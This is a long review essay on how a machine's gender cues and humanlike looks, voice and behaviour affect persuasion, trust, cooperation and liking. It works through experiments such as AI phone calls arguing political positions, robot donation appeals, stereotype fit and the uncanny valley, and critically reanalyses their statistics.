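The most direct test of male and female voices is a 2026 study in *PNAS* by Ethan Busby and colleagues. Political scientists had often found women less persuasive than men but had struggled to explain why, because men and women may differ in their arguments and phrasing as well as their voices. Even a trained actor can't hold everything except the voice constant in a live conversation, but an AI caller can use the same instructions with either kind of voice. The team recruited about 4,300 American adults through a survey company in May and June 2025 (Dolan 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

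Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. For each issue, the researchers combined the answers into one attitude score. They then assigned half the participants to discuss defence and half to discuss aid, balancing the groups by gender and political party. People tend to think of defence as a masculine issue and aid as a feminine one, so the researchers could also test whether a voice persuades better when the topic matches its gender.

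An AI agent then phoned each participant. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), the calls lasted two to three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices with various accents. Software transcribed what the participant said, the language model GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a male or female voice spoke it. The agent asked about the participant's position and then argued for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, but the agent didn't repeat this during the call. Afterwards, the researchers measured participants' attitudes again.

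The calls shifted attitudes in the direction the AI argued for, but the size of the shift did not differ significantly between male and female voices. Women changed their minds more than men, and people moved more on defence than on aid. The researchers assigned the voices at random but couldn't assign listeners' gender, so the difference between men and women listeners is only a correlation.

This null result is much more informative than one from a small robot study. With about 2,150 people hearing each kind of voice, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as d = 0.09, less than half the size researchers usually call small. GPT-4o had the same instructions for both kinds of voice, but its words may have differed because it wrote each reply during the call and people may have spoken differently to a male or female voice. If they did, any resulting differences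 in the replies would be part of the voice's effect, and the overall comparison would include them.

The null result may have one exception. *The Sound of Persuasion*, an earlier abstract by the same researchers, reported "important penalties" for female voices that argued for positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but no such penalty for male voices. The researchers said this was consistent with role congruity theory, which holds that people rate speakers lower when their gender doesn't fit the role. According to Век, the published paper is more cautious and describes a small drop in persuasiveness when female voices defended positions associated with men. The drop appeared in an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

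The cautious version fits the size of the study better. Dividing the sample by topic and by the side the AI took leaves roughly 540 people per kind of voice in each comparison, if the groups were about equal. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.17 but not a much smaller effect, and looking at several subgroups raises the risk of a false positive. The overall result also limits how large the penalty can be. If half the calls with a female voice argued for a position that clashed with stereotypes, a penalty of d = 0.2 in those calls and no difference between voices in the rest would lower the female voices' overall result by 0.1. The study had about a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. So a penalty may exist, but it is probably small unless female voices have an offsetting advantage on other positions.

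### Are people persuaded more by their own sex or the other?

Comparing male and female voices across all listeners can't fully test either hypothesis about matching. If men found female voices more persuasive and women found male voices more persuasive to the same degree, the average difference would be zero.

The phone calls do bear on the Boston result, however, because the opposite-sex effect there was much stronger in men. Men gave more to the female-presenting robot (d = 0.35), while women only slightly preferred the male-presenting one (d = 0.06). If phone calls produced the same effects and half the listeners were men, female voices would come out ahead by about 0.15 on average. Busby and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a difference that large. Their result is good evidence that the Boston pattern doesn't carry over at full strength to political arguments on the phone,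 though a weaker or more symmetrical opposite-sex effect could still exist.

Siegel proposed that people favour the opposite sex when the persuader can see their response, which could explain why studies differ on whether the opposite sex persuades better. In Boston, the robot was facing the visitors when they decided whether to give. In earlier work on virtual humans, discussed in his thesis, people heard an argument about a change in university policy and recorded their opinions privately. Men were more persuaded by a virtual human of their own sex, and women showed only a slight preference of the same kind. But the Boston visitors also favoured the opposite sex in questionnaires they filled in away from the robot, so Siegel had to add the idea that they wanted their ratings to be consistent with their donations.

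The same-sex hypothesis has little direct support from these experiments. It fits the reactance result from Ghazali and colleagues, but their participants didn't trust a robot of their own sex more than one of the other sex. In the studies that Perugia and Lisy reviewed, people responded better to a robot of their own gender about as often as to one of the other gender. University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice* (2026) describes research in which voices similar to the listener's own were more persuasive. That doesn't mean sharing a gender is enough, because two women's voices can still differ in pitch, accent, speed and rhythm.

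Neither hypothesis works well as a general rule. Men in Boston may have given more because the robot sounded female, but having companions present or shaking hands appeared to change that preference. In the sales calls, the voice's effect depended on the customer's gender, the product and the day. If matching matters, its effect seems to depend so much on the situation that a designer couldn't predict from a user's gender alone which voice would persuade them.

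### Why the Boston and phone studies disagree

The simplest explanation is sample size. The phone study had about 50 times as many people as the voice comparison in Boston, which had too few visitors to detect a small effect reliably. Many of Siegel's significant results are also close to the usual threshold for significance. If a few more men had kept their money, the main finding might not have appeared.

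The number of voices may matter just as much. Siegel used one man's recording and one woman's, and he acknowledges that one of them may simply have been more persuasive. Suppose individual voices of the same sex vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the d scale. Two random voices would then typically differ by about 0.28 for reasons unrelated to gender, which is nearly as large as the men's preference in Boston. Testing more visitors with the same two recordings wouldn't reduce this difference. If Busby and colleagues used seven voices of each sex, averaging over them would reduce the typical difference to about 0.11. Even 14 voices are not many, so the phone study is a little less precise than you would expect from its 4,300 participants.

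The tasks also differed. The effect of onlookers suggests that whether people hand over a few dollars in front of a robot depends partly on how they want to appear. In a political call, the listener hears arguments and can judge them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI's advantage over human persuaders comes from supplying more information quickly. If the phone agents persuaded people the same way, their voices would have added little. A gender cue might matter more when a request comes with few reasons.

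People don't always give more money to female-presenting machines, though. IBTimes UK's *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less* (2026) describes a virtual reality experiment in which 189 people paid a female-presenting AI assistant 10.25% less than a male-presenting one for the same work. This doesn't contradict the donation result, because paying an assistant involves judging what its work is worth, whereas donating is a response to a request. But the two results make it unlikely that people are simply more generous to machines that seem female.

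The robot's body might have contributed to the stronger results in Boston by making the voice's gender more noticeable, or by making visitors feel more as if someone were watching them. It can't have directly caused the difference between the voices, because both used the same body. Testing the body's effect would require the same appeal with the same voices, once from a robot in the room and once over the phone, and neither study did this.

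The 17 years between the studies may also have mattered. In 2008, 82% of the Boston visitors said they had never heard of the robot, and few people had talked to a machine that answered back. By 2025, synthetic voices were common, and attitudes to men and women may have changed too. Heyselaar argues that people treat machines more like people when the technology is new to them. If so, gender cues may have less effect than they once did. Yet the virtual-reality experiment found a gender difference in 2026, so people still react to machines' gender at least sometimes. Sample size and the use of only two recorded voices are enough to explain the different results, even if people haven't changed.

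## Gender stereotypes, tasks and trust

Researchers' standard explanation for how a machine's gender might affect trust is that people apply gender stereotypes to machines. A cue such as a deep voice leads people to see a machine as male. Common stereotypes portray men as more competent and assertive and women as warmer and more caring, so people expect a male-presenting machine to be skilled and a female-presenting one to be kind. They trust the machine more if those qualities fit its task. On this account, people should trust a male-presenting robot more to repair a car and a female-presenting one more to comfort a patient.

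Stereotype fit could explain why switching a voice from male to female so rarely has a consistent effect by itself. If a female voice gains trust on some tasks and loses as much on others, the average effect is zero. To test this, researchers compare male-presenting and female-presenting machines on a stereotypically masculine task and a stereotypically feminine one:

fit effect = ½ × [(male − female on the masculine task) + (female − male on the feminine task)]

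Here "male" and "female" are the average ratings of the two versions. A positive result means people rate machines higher when gender and task match. Fit effects can be hard to detect because stereotypes may matter on only one of the two tasks. The effect is then half as large as it would be if stereotypes mattered equally on both, and detecting it takes about four times as many people.

Stereotypes could affect whether people like a machine or take advantage of it, as well as whether they trust it. A result about one of these doesn't establish the others, because people might believe a machine they dislike or take advantage of one they like.

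### Early evidence for stereotype fit

In Nass, Moon and Green (1997), a talking computer taught 40 people, and a second talking computer then assessed the teaching. Only the voices signalled gender. Participants gave more weight to the assessment when it came in a male voice, and they found a dominant manner less friendly in a female voice. They also rated the male-voiced tutor as more informative about computers and the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships.

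Only the result about topics supports stereotype fit, and Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, describe it as weaker than the other two. The sample was also small. With 20 people per voice, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size (d) is about 0.9.

Researchers later ran a similar lesson with 85 American undergraduates, using a tutoring app and modern synthetic voices. Each student heard a male voice teach one topic and a female voice teach the other. In both topics, the voice's gender had no significant effect on how much students remembered or on how competent, knowledgeable, helpful or likeable they found the tutor. However, students rated voices with a Spanish accent as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than voices with an American accent.

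Eyssel and Hegel (2012) showed 60 people a picture of a robot with either short or long hair. People saw the short-haired robot as more assertive and better suited to stereotypically male tasks, and the long-haired one as warmer and better suited to stereotypically female tasks.

Tay, Jung and Park (2014) tested how 164 participants responded to robots that worked in healthcare or security, presented as male or female, and had an outgoing or reserved personality. Participants preferred male-presenting robots in security and female-presenting ones in healthcare. They also preferred outgoing robots in healthcare and reserved ones in security.

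But finding a robot suitable for a job is different from trusting it. Someone who sees a long-haired robot may reasonably guess that it was built for care work, because companies often design robots that way. They could call it suited to nursing without expecting it to do the job better than a short-haired robot. The association also works in reverse, from task to gender. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry found in *How Can I Help You?* that people expected a chatbot with no gender to be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones.

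### Does fit increase trust?

Studies that asked about trust directly have mostly found no effect of matching a robot's gender to the stereotype of its task. Bryant, Borenstein and Howard (2020) asked people how far they would trust a humanoid robot to do various jobs. Trust in its competence did not differ significantly between the male, female and gender-neutral versions. The robot's perceived competence at a job predicted trust better than its gender did.

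Rea and colleagues found no support for many common stereotypes, such as the idea that female-presenting robots are better suited to housework, and concluded that any such effects may be small. However, they signalled their robot's gender with little more than a pronoun, and a stronger cue might have had more effect.

Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots Performing Gender Stereotypical Tasks*, separated two kinds of trust. Capacity trust is confidence that a robot is skilled and reliable, which resembles the male stereotype. Moral trust is confidence that it is sincere and ethical, which is closer to the female one. In an online study, 89 people saw a picture of Pepper with a blue tie and the name Alexander, or with a pink scarf and the name Alexandra. They read that the robot either analysed medical data to plan treatments or gave patients emotional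 support. The average capacity trust, on a seven-point scale, was:

| Task | Male-presenting robot | Female-presenting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical data | 5.09 | 4.90 |
| Emotional support | 4.70 | 4.46 |

The fit effect is ½ × [(5.09 − 4.90) + (4.46 − 4.70)] = −0.025, which is almost zero. The male-presenting robot scored slightly but not significantly higher on both tasks. People had more capacity trust in a robot that analysed data, whatever its gender (d = 0.47). Neither gender nor task had a significant effect on moral trust.

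This result is good evidence against a large fit effect on capacity trust, but not against a small one. With 89 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.35 points. Participants may also have been comparing a somewhat feminine robot with a very feminine one. In a pretest with 12 people, even the robot with the tie scored 5.56 on a scale from 1 (mostly male) to 9 (mostly female), slightly on the female side.

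### A sewing box and a toolbox

In some experiments, the task mattered more than the robot's gender. Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues (2014), in *Keep an Eye on the Task!*, had 73 people sort objects on a touchscreen table while a NAO robot gave instructions. Half sorted tools into a toolbox and half sorted sewing equipment into a sewing box. The robot was either called Nero, with a male voice, or Nera, with a female voice.

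People who had sorted tools were more willing to accept the robot's help in future, averaging 5.09 out of 7 compared with 3.69 for the sewing task (d = 0.76). They also saw the robot as more humanlike and as having more of a mind. None of these effects depended on the robot's gender.

Three of the robot's 15 instructions about where to put things named a compartment that was too small. Choosing such a compartment counted as an error, so people could make errors by obeying the robot. They made about 3 errors with the sewing equipment and 1.8 with the tools. Kuchenbrandt and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap came from people following the robot's wrong instructions more often in the sewing task. The sewing group therefore deferred more to the robot when it was wrong, and was also less willing to accept its help again.

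It isn't clear that gender stereotypes about the tasks caused these differences. The study used only one sewing box and one toolbox, and the size of a sewing item may be harder to judge on a screen than the size of a tool. Participants rated the sewing task as slightly easier, but they may not have noticed their own mistakes. Testing several feminine and masculine tasks would help separate the effect of the stereotypes from the effect of the particular items in each box.

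In this experiment, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues found no significant interaction between the robot's gender and the type of task in how many errors people made. Their sample could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.66 or larger, so they might have missed a modest one. Later researchers have sometimes misread the result, including Neuteboom and de Graaf, who cite it as evidence that people make more errors when a robot's gender doesn't fit its task.

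The robot's gender had a significant effect only on speed. Men took 4.96 seconds per item with the male-presenting robot and 5.85 with the female-presenting one, while women were about equally fast with both. Women ignored the robot's usable suggestions more often than men did, regardless of its gender.

### Female-presenting machines in masculine roles

Two recent studies suggest that stereotypes affect female- and male-presenting machines differently. Grassini and Guidi showed 314 people an AI-generated picture of a masculine or feminine robot, with a masculine personality description, a feminine one or none. Participants rated how well the robot suited five masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike and performing surgery, and five feminine ones, such as preparing meals and caring for a child.

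On the masculine tasks, the masculine robot scored 4.78 out of 7 and the feminine one 4.29 (d ≈ 0.4). On the feminine tasks, both scored 4.06. Averaged across the two types of task, matching the robot's gender to the task raised its score by about 0.25 points, all of it from the masculine tasks. A feminine personality also made a robot seem less suitable for masculine tasks but no more suitable for feminine ones.

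The two sets of tasks differed in more than gender. Steering a car is fairly mechanical, whereas most of the feminine tasks involved looking after people. Participants may have thought that no robot should provide therapy. Grassini and Guidi also point to earlier work in which female-presenting robots seemed better suited to feminine tasks only if they looked very human. Their own robots did not look very human, averaging between 2 and 2.5 for human likeness in every group.

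The robot's gender had no significant effect on a combined score for trust, desire to interact and acceptance of help (p = 0.79). With about 157 people per robot, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.32, so a medium-sized overall effect on trust is unlikely. But participants rated their trust in the robot in general, not for each task. If people trusted the feminine robot less to repair a bike but more to cook dinner, those differences could cancel out in the score.

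Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, measured how credible people found assistants doing particular tasks. Their measure of credibility combined competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Assistants that people saw as very feminine were most credible on feminine tasks and least credible on masculine ones. The credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task, and people had no overall preference for either gender.

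This is the clearest recent support for stereotype fit, but the result depends partly on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was. Researchers can't randomly assign that impression the way they can assign a female face. People who see an assistant as very feminine may also hold stronger stereotypes about women, so the task would affect their responses more even if the assistant's design had little effect.

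In both studies, female-presenting machines fared worst in masculine roles. Busby and colleagues also found a small penalty for female voices defending positions associated with men, though that analysis was exploratory. One possible reason is that people see robots and computers as male by default, so a male-presenting assistant doesn't stand out in any role. However, the studies' findings conflict on whether a feminine design helps with feminine tasks.

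Bernotat and colleagues' work on body shape doesn't fit this pattern. They showed people a picture of a robot and asked about cognitive trust, which is confidence in its abilities, and affective trust, which is closer to feeling emotionally safe with it. People reported more of both kinds in the female-presenting robot. If stereotypes determined trust, that robot should have scored higher only on affective trust, and the male-presenting one on cognitive trust. Participants may have found the female-presenting robot more pleasant and rated it higher on everything. They also saw only a picture, so they never had to depend on the robot.

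### Whose influence people accept

*Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports two experiments on whether people would change a decision because of a machine's advice, which credibility ratings don't establish. It starts from a sociological theory of status, which holds that groups defer to members they expect to be more competent and that these expectations tend to favour men.

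In the first experiment, participants made decisions with a partner whom the researchers presented as a man, a woman, a male AI or a female AI. Women influenced participants less than men did, but the female AI influenced them as much as the male AI or men did. The second experiment used two types of task and again found no effect of the AI's gender.

The comparison with human partners makes this null result more useful because it shows that the task could reveal gender bias. Participants were biased against women, but the bias did not extend to AI. Perhaps people assume that the same software produces an AI's advice whichever gender its designers choose, so its gender is little guide to the advice's quality, while they can't assume the same about two different people.

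### Who may say no without seeming harsh?

People may dislike a machine that refuses a request, even if it is right to refuse. Refusing on moral grounds implies that the other person wanted something wrong. Linguists call this a threat to "face", the public image that people try to protect. Because many people expect women to be supportive, Jackson and colleagues predicted that people would judge a female-presenting robot more harshly for refusing.

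In one study, 118 Americans watched videos of a NAO robot teaching a man and a woman the board game Battleship. The robot was called Bob or Alice, with a matching voice and blue or pink subtitles. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check whether the absent player's wallet had money in it. The robot refused, either with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to do that?") or by telling the player that the request was wrong.

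Tone mattered more than gender. Participants found the robot too harsh when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint, and not harsh enough when it responded to the wallet request with a mild question. Gender had smaller and more complicated effects:

- Participants tended to find a robot of their own gender less harsh.
- Men tended to like the male-presenting robot more after a rebuke and the female-presenting one less.
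- Women tended to prefer a robot that refused someone of the robot's own gender.
- The robot seemed too polite when it refused the man, which suggests that people would have accepted a blunter refusal.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that a male-presenting robot may be able to refuse commands more easily than a female-presenting one. The evidence comes mainly from male participants, and follow-up tests found no significant difference between individual pairs of conditions. The researchers varied five factors, which gives 31 possible main effects and interactions for each of four measures, or 124 tests in total. About six of these would be significant by chance alone. Each combination of participant, robot and player gender also had only about 15 participants. The result about tone is much stronger and agrees with an earlier experiment.

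People's dislike of a machine can also depend on whether its decision benefits them. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), a human or AI manager, presented as male or female, chose one member of a team for an award. Participants had no strong preference between managers beforehand. Afterwards, winners rated their managers as more trustworthy, competent and fair than losers did. Winners responded better to male managers, while losers were especially negative about female managers, most of all female AI managers.

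Stereotypes may therefore matter more once people have a reason to be annoyed. If so, experiments in which a robot is merely helpful would miss part of the effect. But when people have just lost an award, their ratings of a manager's competence may reflect disappointment more than distrust.

### Paying less for the same work

In a virtual-reality experiment, people paid a female-presenting assistant 10.25% less than a male-presenting one. The experiment took place in a simulated office (The Irish Times, *Female-looking AI agents were paid less than male ones in virtual office*, 2026). The assistants were called Johan and Johanna (Tilo, *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*, 2026). Their names, voices and avatars also influenced trust and how human the assistants seemed, according to IBTimes UK.

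A percentage alone doesn't measure the effect against the ordinary variation between people. A gap of 10.25% would be d = 0.34 if the standard deviation of the payments was 30% of the average payment, and about 0.2 if it was 50%.

The gap also doesn't show that participants believed Johanna less. An employer can rely fully on someone's work and still underpay them, and an AI assistant can't complain or leave. Participants may also have assumed that Johanna's kind of work normally earns less, which would be a stereotype about pay rather than competence.

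### Cooperation and exploitation

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) measured whether people take advantage of a machine. They recruited 402 people to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other player does, each earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Labels described each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or having no gender.

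Participants also predicted what their partner would do, which helps explain why they defected. Someone who defects is exploiting the partner if they expect cooperation, and acting out of distrust if they expect defection.

People cooperated with AI partners almost as often as with humans (49% and 52%, not a significant difference), but their reasons for defecting differed. Exploitation accounted for 41% of defections against AI and 30% of those against humans. That share was highest for AI partners labelled female. People who defected against male-labelled partners usually did so out of distrust.

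People cooperated with 55% of female-labelled AI partners and 40% of male-labelled ones, and both men and women favoured the female label. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025) summarises this as people exploiting female-labelled AI and distrusting male-labelled AI, which could wrongly suggest that people treat female-labelled partners worse.

The published percentages make it possible to work out how often people exploited a partner whom they expected to cooperate. These figures combine human and AI partners:

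| Partner's label | Expected to cooperate | Exploited, of all partners | Exploited, of those expected to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 11% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 66% | 22% | 34% |
| No gender | 61% | 19% | 31% |

People exploited female-labelled partners almost twice as often as male-labelled ones, but they also expected cooperation from female-labelled partners almost twice as often. When people expected cooperation, they exploited both at the same rate. The label therefore seems to have affected people's expectations of a partner more than their willingness to exploit one. People treated partners labelled female, non-binary or genderless fairly similarly, and only male-labelled partners stood out.

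This supports the first part of the stereotype mechanism, because a single word and an icon were enough to change expectations. People who expect a machine to be cooperative are more likely to work with it, but they also have more chances to take advantage of it.

We can't tell from the combined figures whether the equal rates hold for AI partners alone. People may feel freer to exploit a female-labelled bot than a woman, and Bazazi and colleagues found that exploitation made up a larger share of defections against the bot. But exploiting a bot in a game deprives no one of winnings they could use, so it is weaker evidence of ill will than exploiting a person.

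## How humanlike looks, voice and behaviour change trust

Designers can give a machine other human traits besides gender. They can build a robot with a head and arms, give it a natural voice, or program it to nod and look at whoever is speaking. Researchers often call all of this "anthropomorphic design", but looks, voice and behaviour are separate choices. For example, a smart speaker has a humanlike voice without a humanlike body, and the robot Pepper has a face and arms but can stand motionless while it talks.

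Behaviour is the broadest category, because it includes how a machine moves, where it looks and what it says about itself. If people trust a robot with a face, a warm voice and lively gestures more than a metal box, we can't tell which of these features increased their trust.

### Why human likeness might raise or lower trust

People may trust a humanlike machine more because they attribute a mind to it. Psychologists distinguish between agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain or fear. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), people readily credit machines with some agency but think of them as unable to feel. Someone who credits a robot with agency may assume it has reasons for its advice, and if they think it can feel, they may also expect it to care about them.

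Familiarity could matter too, since people have a lifetime of practice reading faces and voices and may find a humanlike machine easier to predict. Social presence, the sense of being with another social being, could also matter. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that used eye gaze made people feel more moral pressure and led them to donate more. In another, people felt less responsible for a task when they shared it with a humanlike robot than with a machinelike one. Both effects could make people defer to a robot without trusting it more.

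Humanlike design may also reduce trust. A robot that looks almost human may make people uneasy. People may also expect a robot with a face and a fluent voice to be able to hold a conversation, and be more disappointed when it misunderstands them. Some people assume that machines are objective and accurate, which researchers call the machine heuristic. They may trust a humanlike design less because it seems less like a machine.

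A mismatch between looks and voice can also reduce trust. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, people were less willing to share private information with an on-screen agent that had a machinelike face and a human voice, or a human face and a machinelike voice. They trusted the agent more when its face and voice matched, even if both were machinelike. So the same voice might raise trust in one robot and lower it in another, depending on how each looks.

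### The ABOT scale

Many researchers compare how closely robots resemble humans using the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), which Phillips, Zhao, Ullman and Malle published in 2018. It contains pictures of real robots with at least one humanlike feature. People rated each picture from 0 (not humanlike) to 100 (just like a human), and the average is the robot's score. Nadine, a robot with silicone skin and hair that its makers modelled on a living woman, scores about 97. NAO scores about 46 and Pepper about 42. A Roomba would be close to 0.

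The database also records which features each robot has, in four groups: surface features such as skin and hair, facial features, body parts such as arms and hands, and mechanical means of moving such as wheels. A robot with a detailed head and no body can therefore have a similar score to one with a full body and a blank face. The ROBO-GAP gender ratings are for robots from the same database.

An ABOT score describes only how humanlike a robot looks in a still picture. Pepper scores 42 whether it gestures or stands still, and whether it speaks naturally or beeps. Researchers can use the score to choose robots that look more or less human, but not to predict how human a robot will seem after ten minutes of conversation.

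### What the pooled experiments found

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) is the broadest summary of the evidence, covering 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and 187 effect sizes. Overall, humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect on how people responded to robots. The benefit was most consistent for robots in social roles, and was not clear for perceived safety, empathy or task performance.

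That overall effect is a poor guide to trust because most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, such as how intelligent or lifelike it seemed. People can find a robot more lifelike without being more willing to depend on it.

Xu and colleagues looked at trust specifically. They pooled 44 comparisons between a more humanlike and a more machinelike version of a robot, chatbot or voice assistant, with a total sample of 4,147. The correlation between human likeness and trust was between r = 0.14 and r = 0.17. With groups of equal size, a correlation converts to an effect size as follows:

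d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

This gives d = 0.28 to 0.35, which is small. The result is a range because some studies reported only that an effect was not significant, without giving its size. Xu and colleagues calculated the average once with these effects set to zero and once without them. The table converts their separate results for each kind of feature into d:

| Humanlike feature | Comparisons | Effect on trust (d) |
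|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.26 |
| Facial expressions and gaze | 6 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Movement | 8 | 0.41 to 0.65 |
| Language | 7 | 0.46 |

Appearance had the smallest effect, and its confidence interval included zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that unease about very humanlike designs, or the machine heuristic, may have cancelled out some of the benefit. People may also have become used to humanlike robots from films and products. The order of the other features is uncertain because the effects of language, movement and facial cues didn't differ reliably from one another.

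The categories also mix different kinds of comparison. Only five of the eight voice comparisons set a human voice against an artificial one. Averaging those five with the same weights gives d ≈ 0.21, and the effect in the largest, with 640 people, was only about 0.14. The search for studies ended in May 2020, and synthetic voices have become much more natural since then. Replacing a modern synthetic voice with a human recording would probably matter even less, though replacing a flat, robotic voice might still help.

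One of the language comparisons was between a robot that made errors and one that didn't, and the error-free version was counted as more humanlike. That isn't really a difference in human likeness, and it shows how loosely researchers can use the term "humanlike". Leaving this comparison out lowers the effect of language from 0.46 to about 0.41, so it doesn't explain the result.

A bigger limitation is that Xu and colleagues excluded five articles for measuring behaviour, such as how people divided resources, rather than attitudes. Their results therefore concern what people said about trust, not whether they relied on robots or complied with them. They also found larger effects when the robot was physically present and smaller effects in university samples. If that pattern is real, experiments that show students pictures of robots will tend to underestimate the effect of humanlike design.

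Recent experiments with robot eyes are less encouraging than the pooled result for facial cues. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), trust didn't differ between three versions of a robot at any of the four measurements, but with only about 40 participants, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. Trust also fell after trials in which the robot worked properly and rose after it made errors, so participants may not have noticed the errors. In a 2026 follow-up on an industrial robot, *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, trust was slightly lower with eyes than with arrows, but the researchers didn't test whether that difference was significant.

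### Children and humanlike robots

Children may respond differently from adults. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) pooled 20 studies in which children, about eight years old on average, met a robot in person. The researchers separated competency trust, the belief that a robot is capable and reliable, from social trust, the belief that it will keep its word. A researcher might test competency trust by seeing whether a child accepts a robot's name for an unfamiliar object, and social trust by asking whether the child would tell the robot a secret.

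When Stower and colleagues analysed social and competency trust together, children placed less competency trust in humanlike robots (d = −0.26, p = 0.008). The effect on social trust was positive but not significant (d = 0.18). Stower and colleagues suggest that a humanlike robot may raise expectations it then fails to meet, or that children may associate a machinelike robot with a computer's intelligence.

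This result is fragile, because the effect of human likeness was positive and not significant (d = 0.17, p = 0.17) when the researchers analysed competency trust by itself. One extreme result seems to explain why the direction changed. The separate analyses contained 12 effects on competency trust and 14 on social trust, but the combined analysis contained 25 rather than 26. The estimated effect of a robot's mistakes on competency trust also fell from 1.80 in the separate analysis to 0.20 in the combined one.

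That estimate of 1.80 is also strange. Stower and colleagues counted making mistakes as a humanlike trait, so the estimate implies that children trusted a robot far more when it made mistakes. But according to their own summary of the two studies behind it, one found no consistent difference and the other found that the robot lost credibility.

The meta-analysis also grouped very different comparisons under "humanlike", including some between a robot and an actual human. The typical study in it had only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the average size. It is plausible that a humanlike design makes children doubt a robot's competence, but these data are too weak to support that with much confidence.

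### The uncanny valley

The best-known argument against making robots very humanlike is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost but not quite human. At that point, liking drops sharply and people find the robots eerie. Liking rises again as robots become indistinguishable from people, so a graph of liking against human likeness has a valley in it. Mori based the graph on his own impressions, and he expected movement to make the valley deeper.

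Researchers disagree about what causes the uncanny valley. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman describe several theories in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (2021). People may feel uneasy because they struggle to decide whether they are looking at a human or a machine, or because they notice a mismatch, such as realistic skin around doll-like eyes. An evolved instinct to avoid disease may also make people recoil from a face that looks slightly wrong.

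Another theory is that people dislike the idea of a machine with feelings. Jang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found a computer more unnerving when it was described as able to feel hunger and fear than when it was described as able only to plan and act, although it looked the same. But they also cite a later analysis of many studies, in which a machine's looks often mattered more than its description, and the description made almost no difference when people could see the machine.

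The results of two meta-analyses of the uncanny valley seem to conflict. Diel and colleagues combined 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large effect (g = 1.01, 95% CI 0.80 to 1.22). Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, combined 131 ratings of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. They found that liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off without dropping.

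The difference comes largely from what participants looked at. In many of the studies that Diel and colleagues analysed, researchers had altered the images, for example by distorting a face or blending a robot's face with a human one. Distorted faces produced the largest effect (g = 1.46). But comparisons between existing figures, such as robots, androids and computer-animated characters, also produced a large effect (g = 1.20), so the uncanny valley isn't just a result of image editing.

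Mara and colleagues included only real robots, or photographs and videos of them, and hardly any looked human enough to fall into the valley. On a five-point scale of human likeness, the median robot scored 2.61, and very few scored above 3.5. A third of the ratings were of NAO, which is also below the middle of the ABOT scale. Mara and colleagues conclude that their data can neither confirm nor reject the drop. Their results cover a different part of the curve from those of Diel and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

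Their analysis is more informative about the robots people are likely to meet today. Human likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in how much different groups liked a robot. Moving robots seemed more humanlike than static ones but not more likeable. Robots that talked or made sounds were more likeable than silent ones but didn't seem significantly more human. So making a robot more humanlike is partly a different goal from making it more likeable. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) reports a suggestion from the University of Glasgow that animal-like or anime-style faces and voices may have the most emotional appeal.

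Neither meta-analysis establishes how the uncanny valley affects trust. Mara and colleagues measured liking, and Diel and colleagues mostly combined measures of feelings such as eeriness and threat. A patient could find an android nurse creepy and still believe its blood-pressure reading. The best direct evidence comes from Mathur and Reichling (2016), who had people play an investment game with pictures of real robots' faces. The valley affected both how much people liked the robots and how far they trusted them with money. But the players saw only faces and had no record of the robots' performance, which is when looks should matter most.

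### Pleasant voices and perceived risk

A humanlike voice may affect trust by making a machine more enjoyable to use. The University of Kansas's *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human likeness had no direct link with perceived risk once the researchers accounted for enjoyment.

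The relationship was also nonlinear, with perceived risk falling faster as people became more comfortable with the assistant. Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, argues that people rely on how an assistant makes them feel because they can't easily judge the technology behind it.

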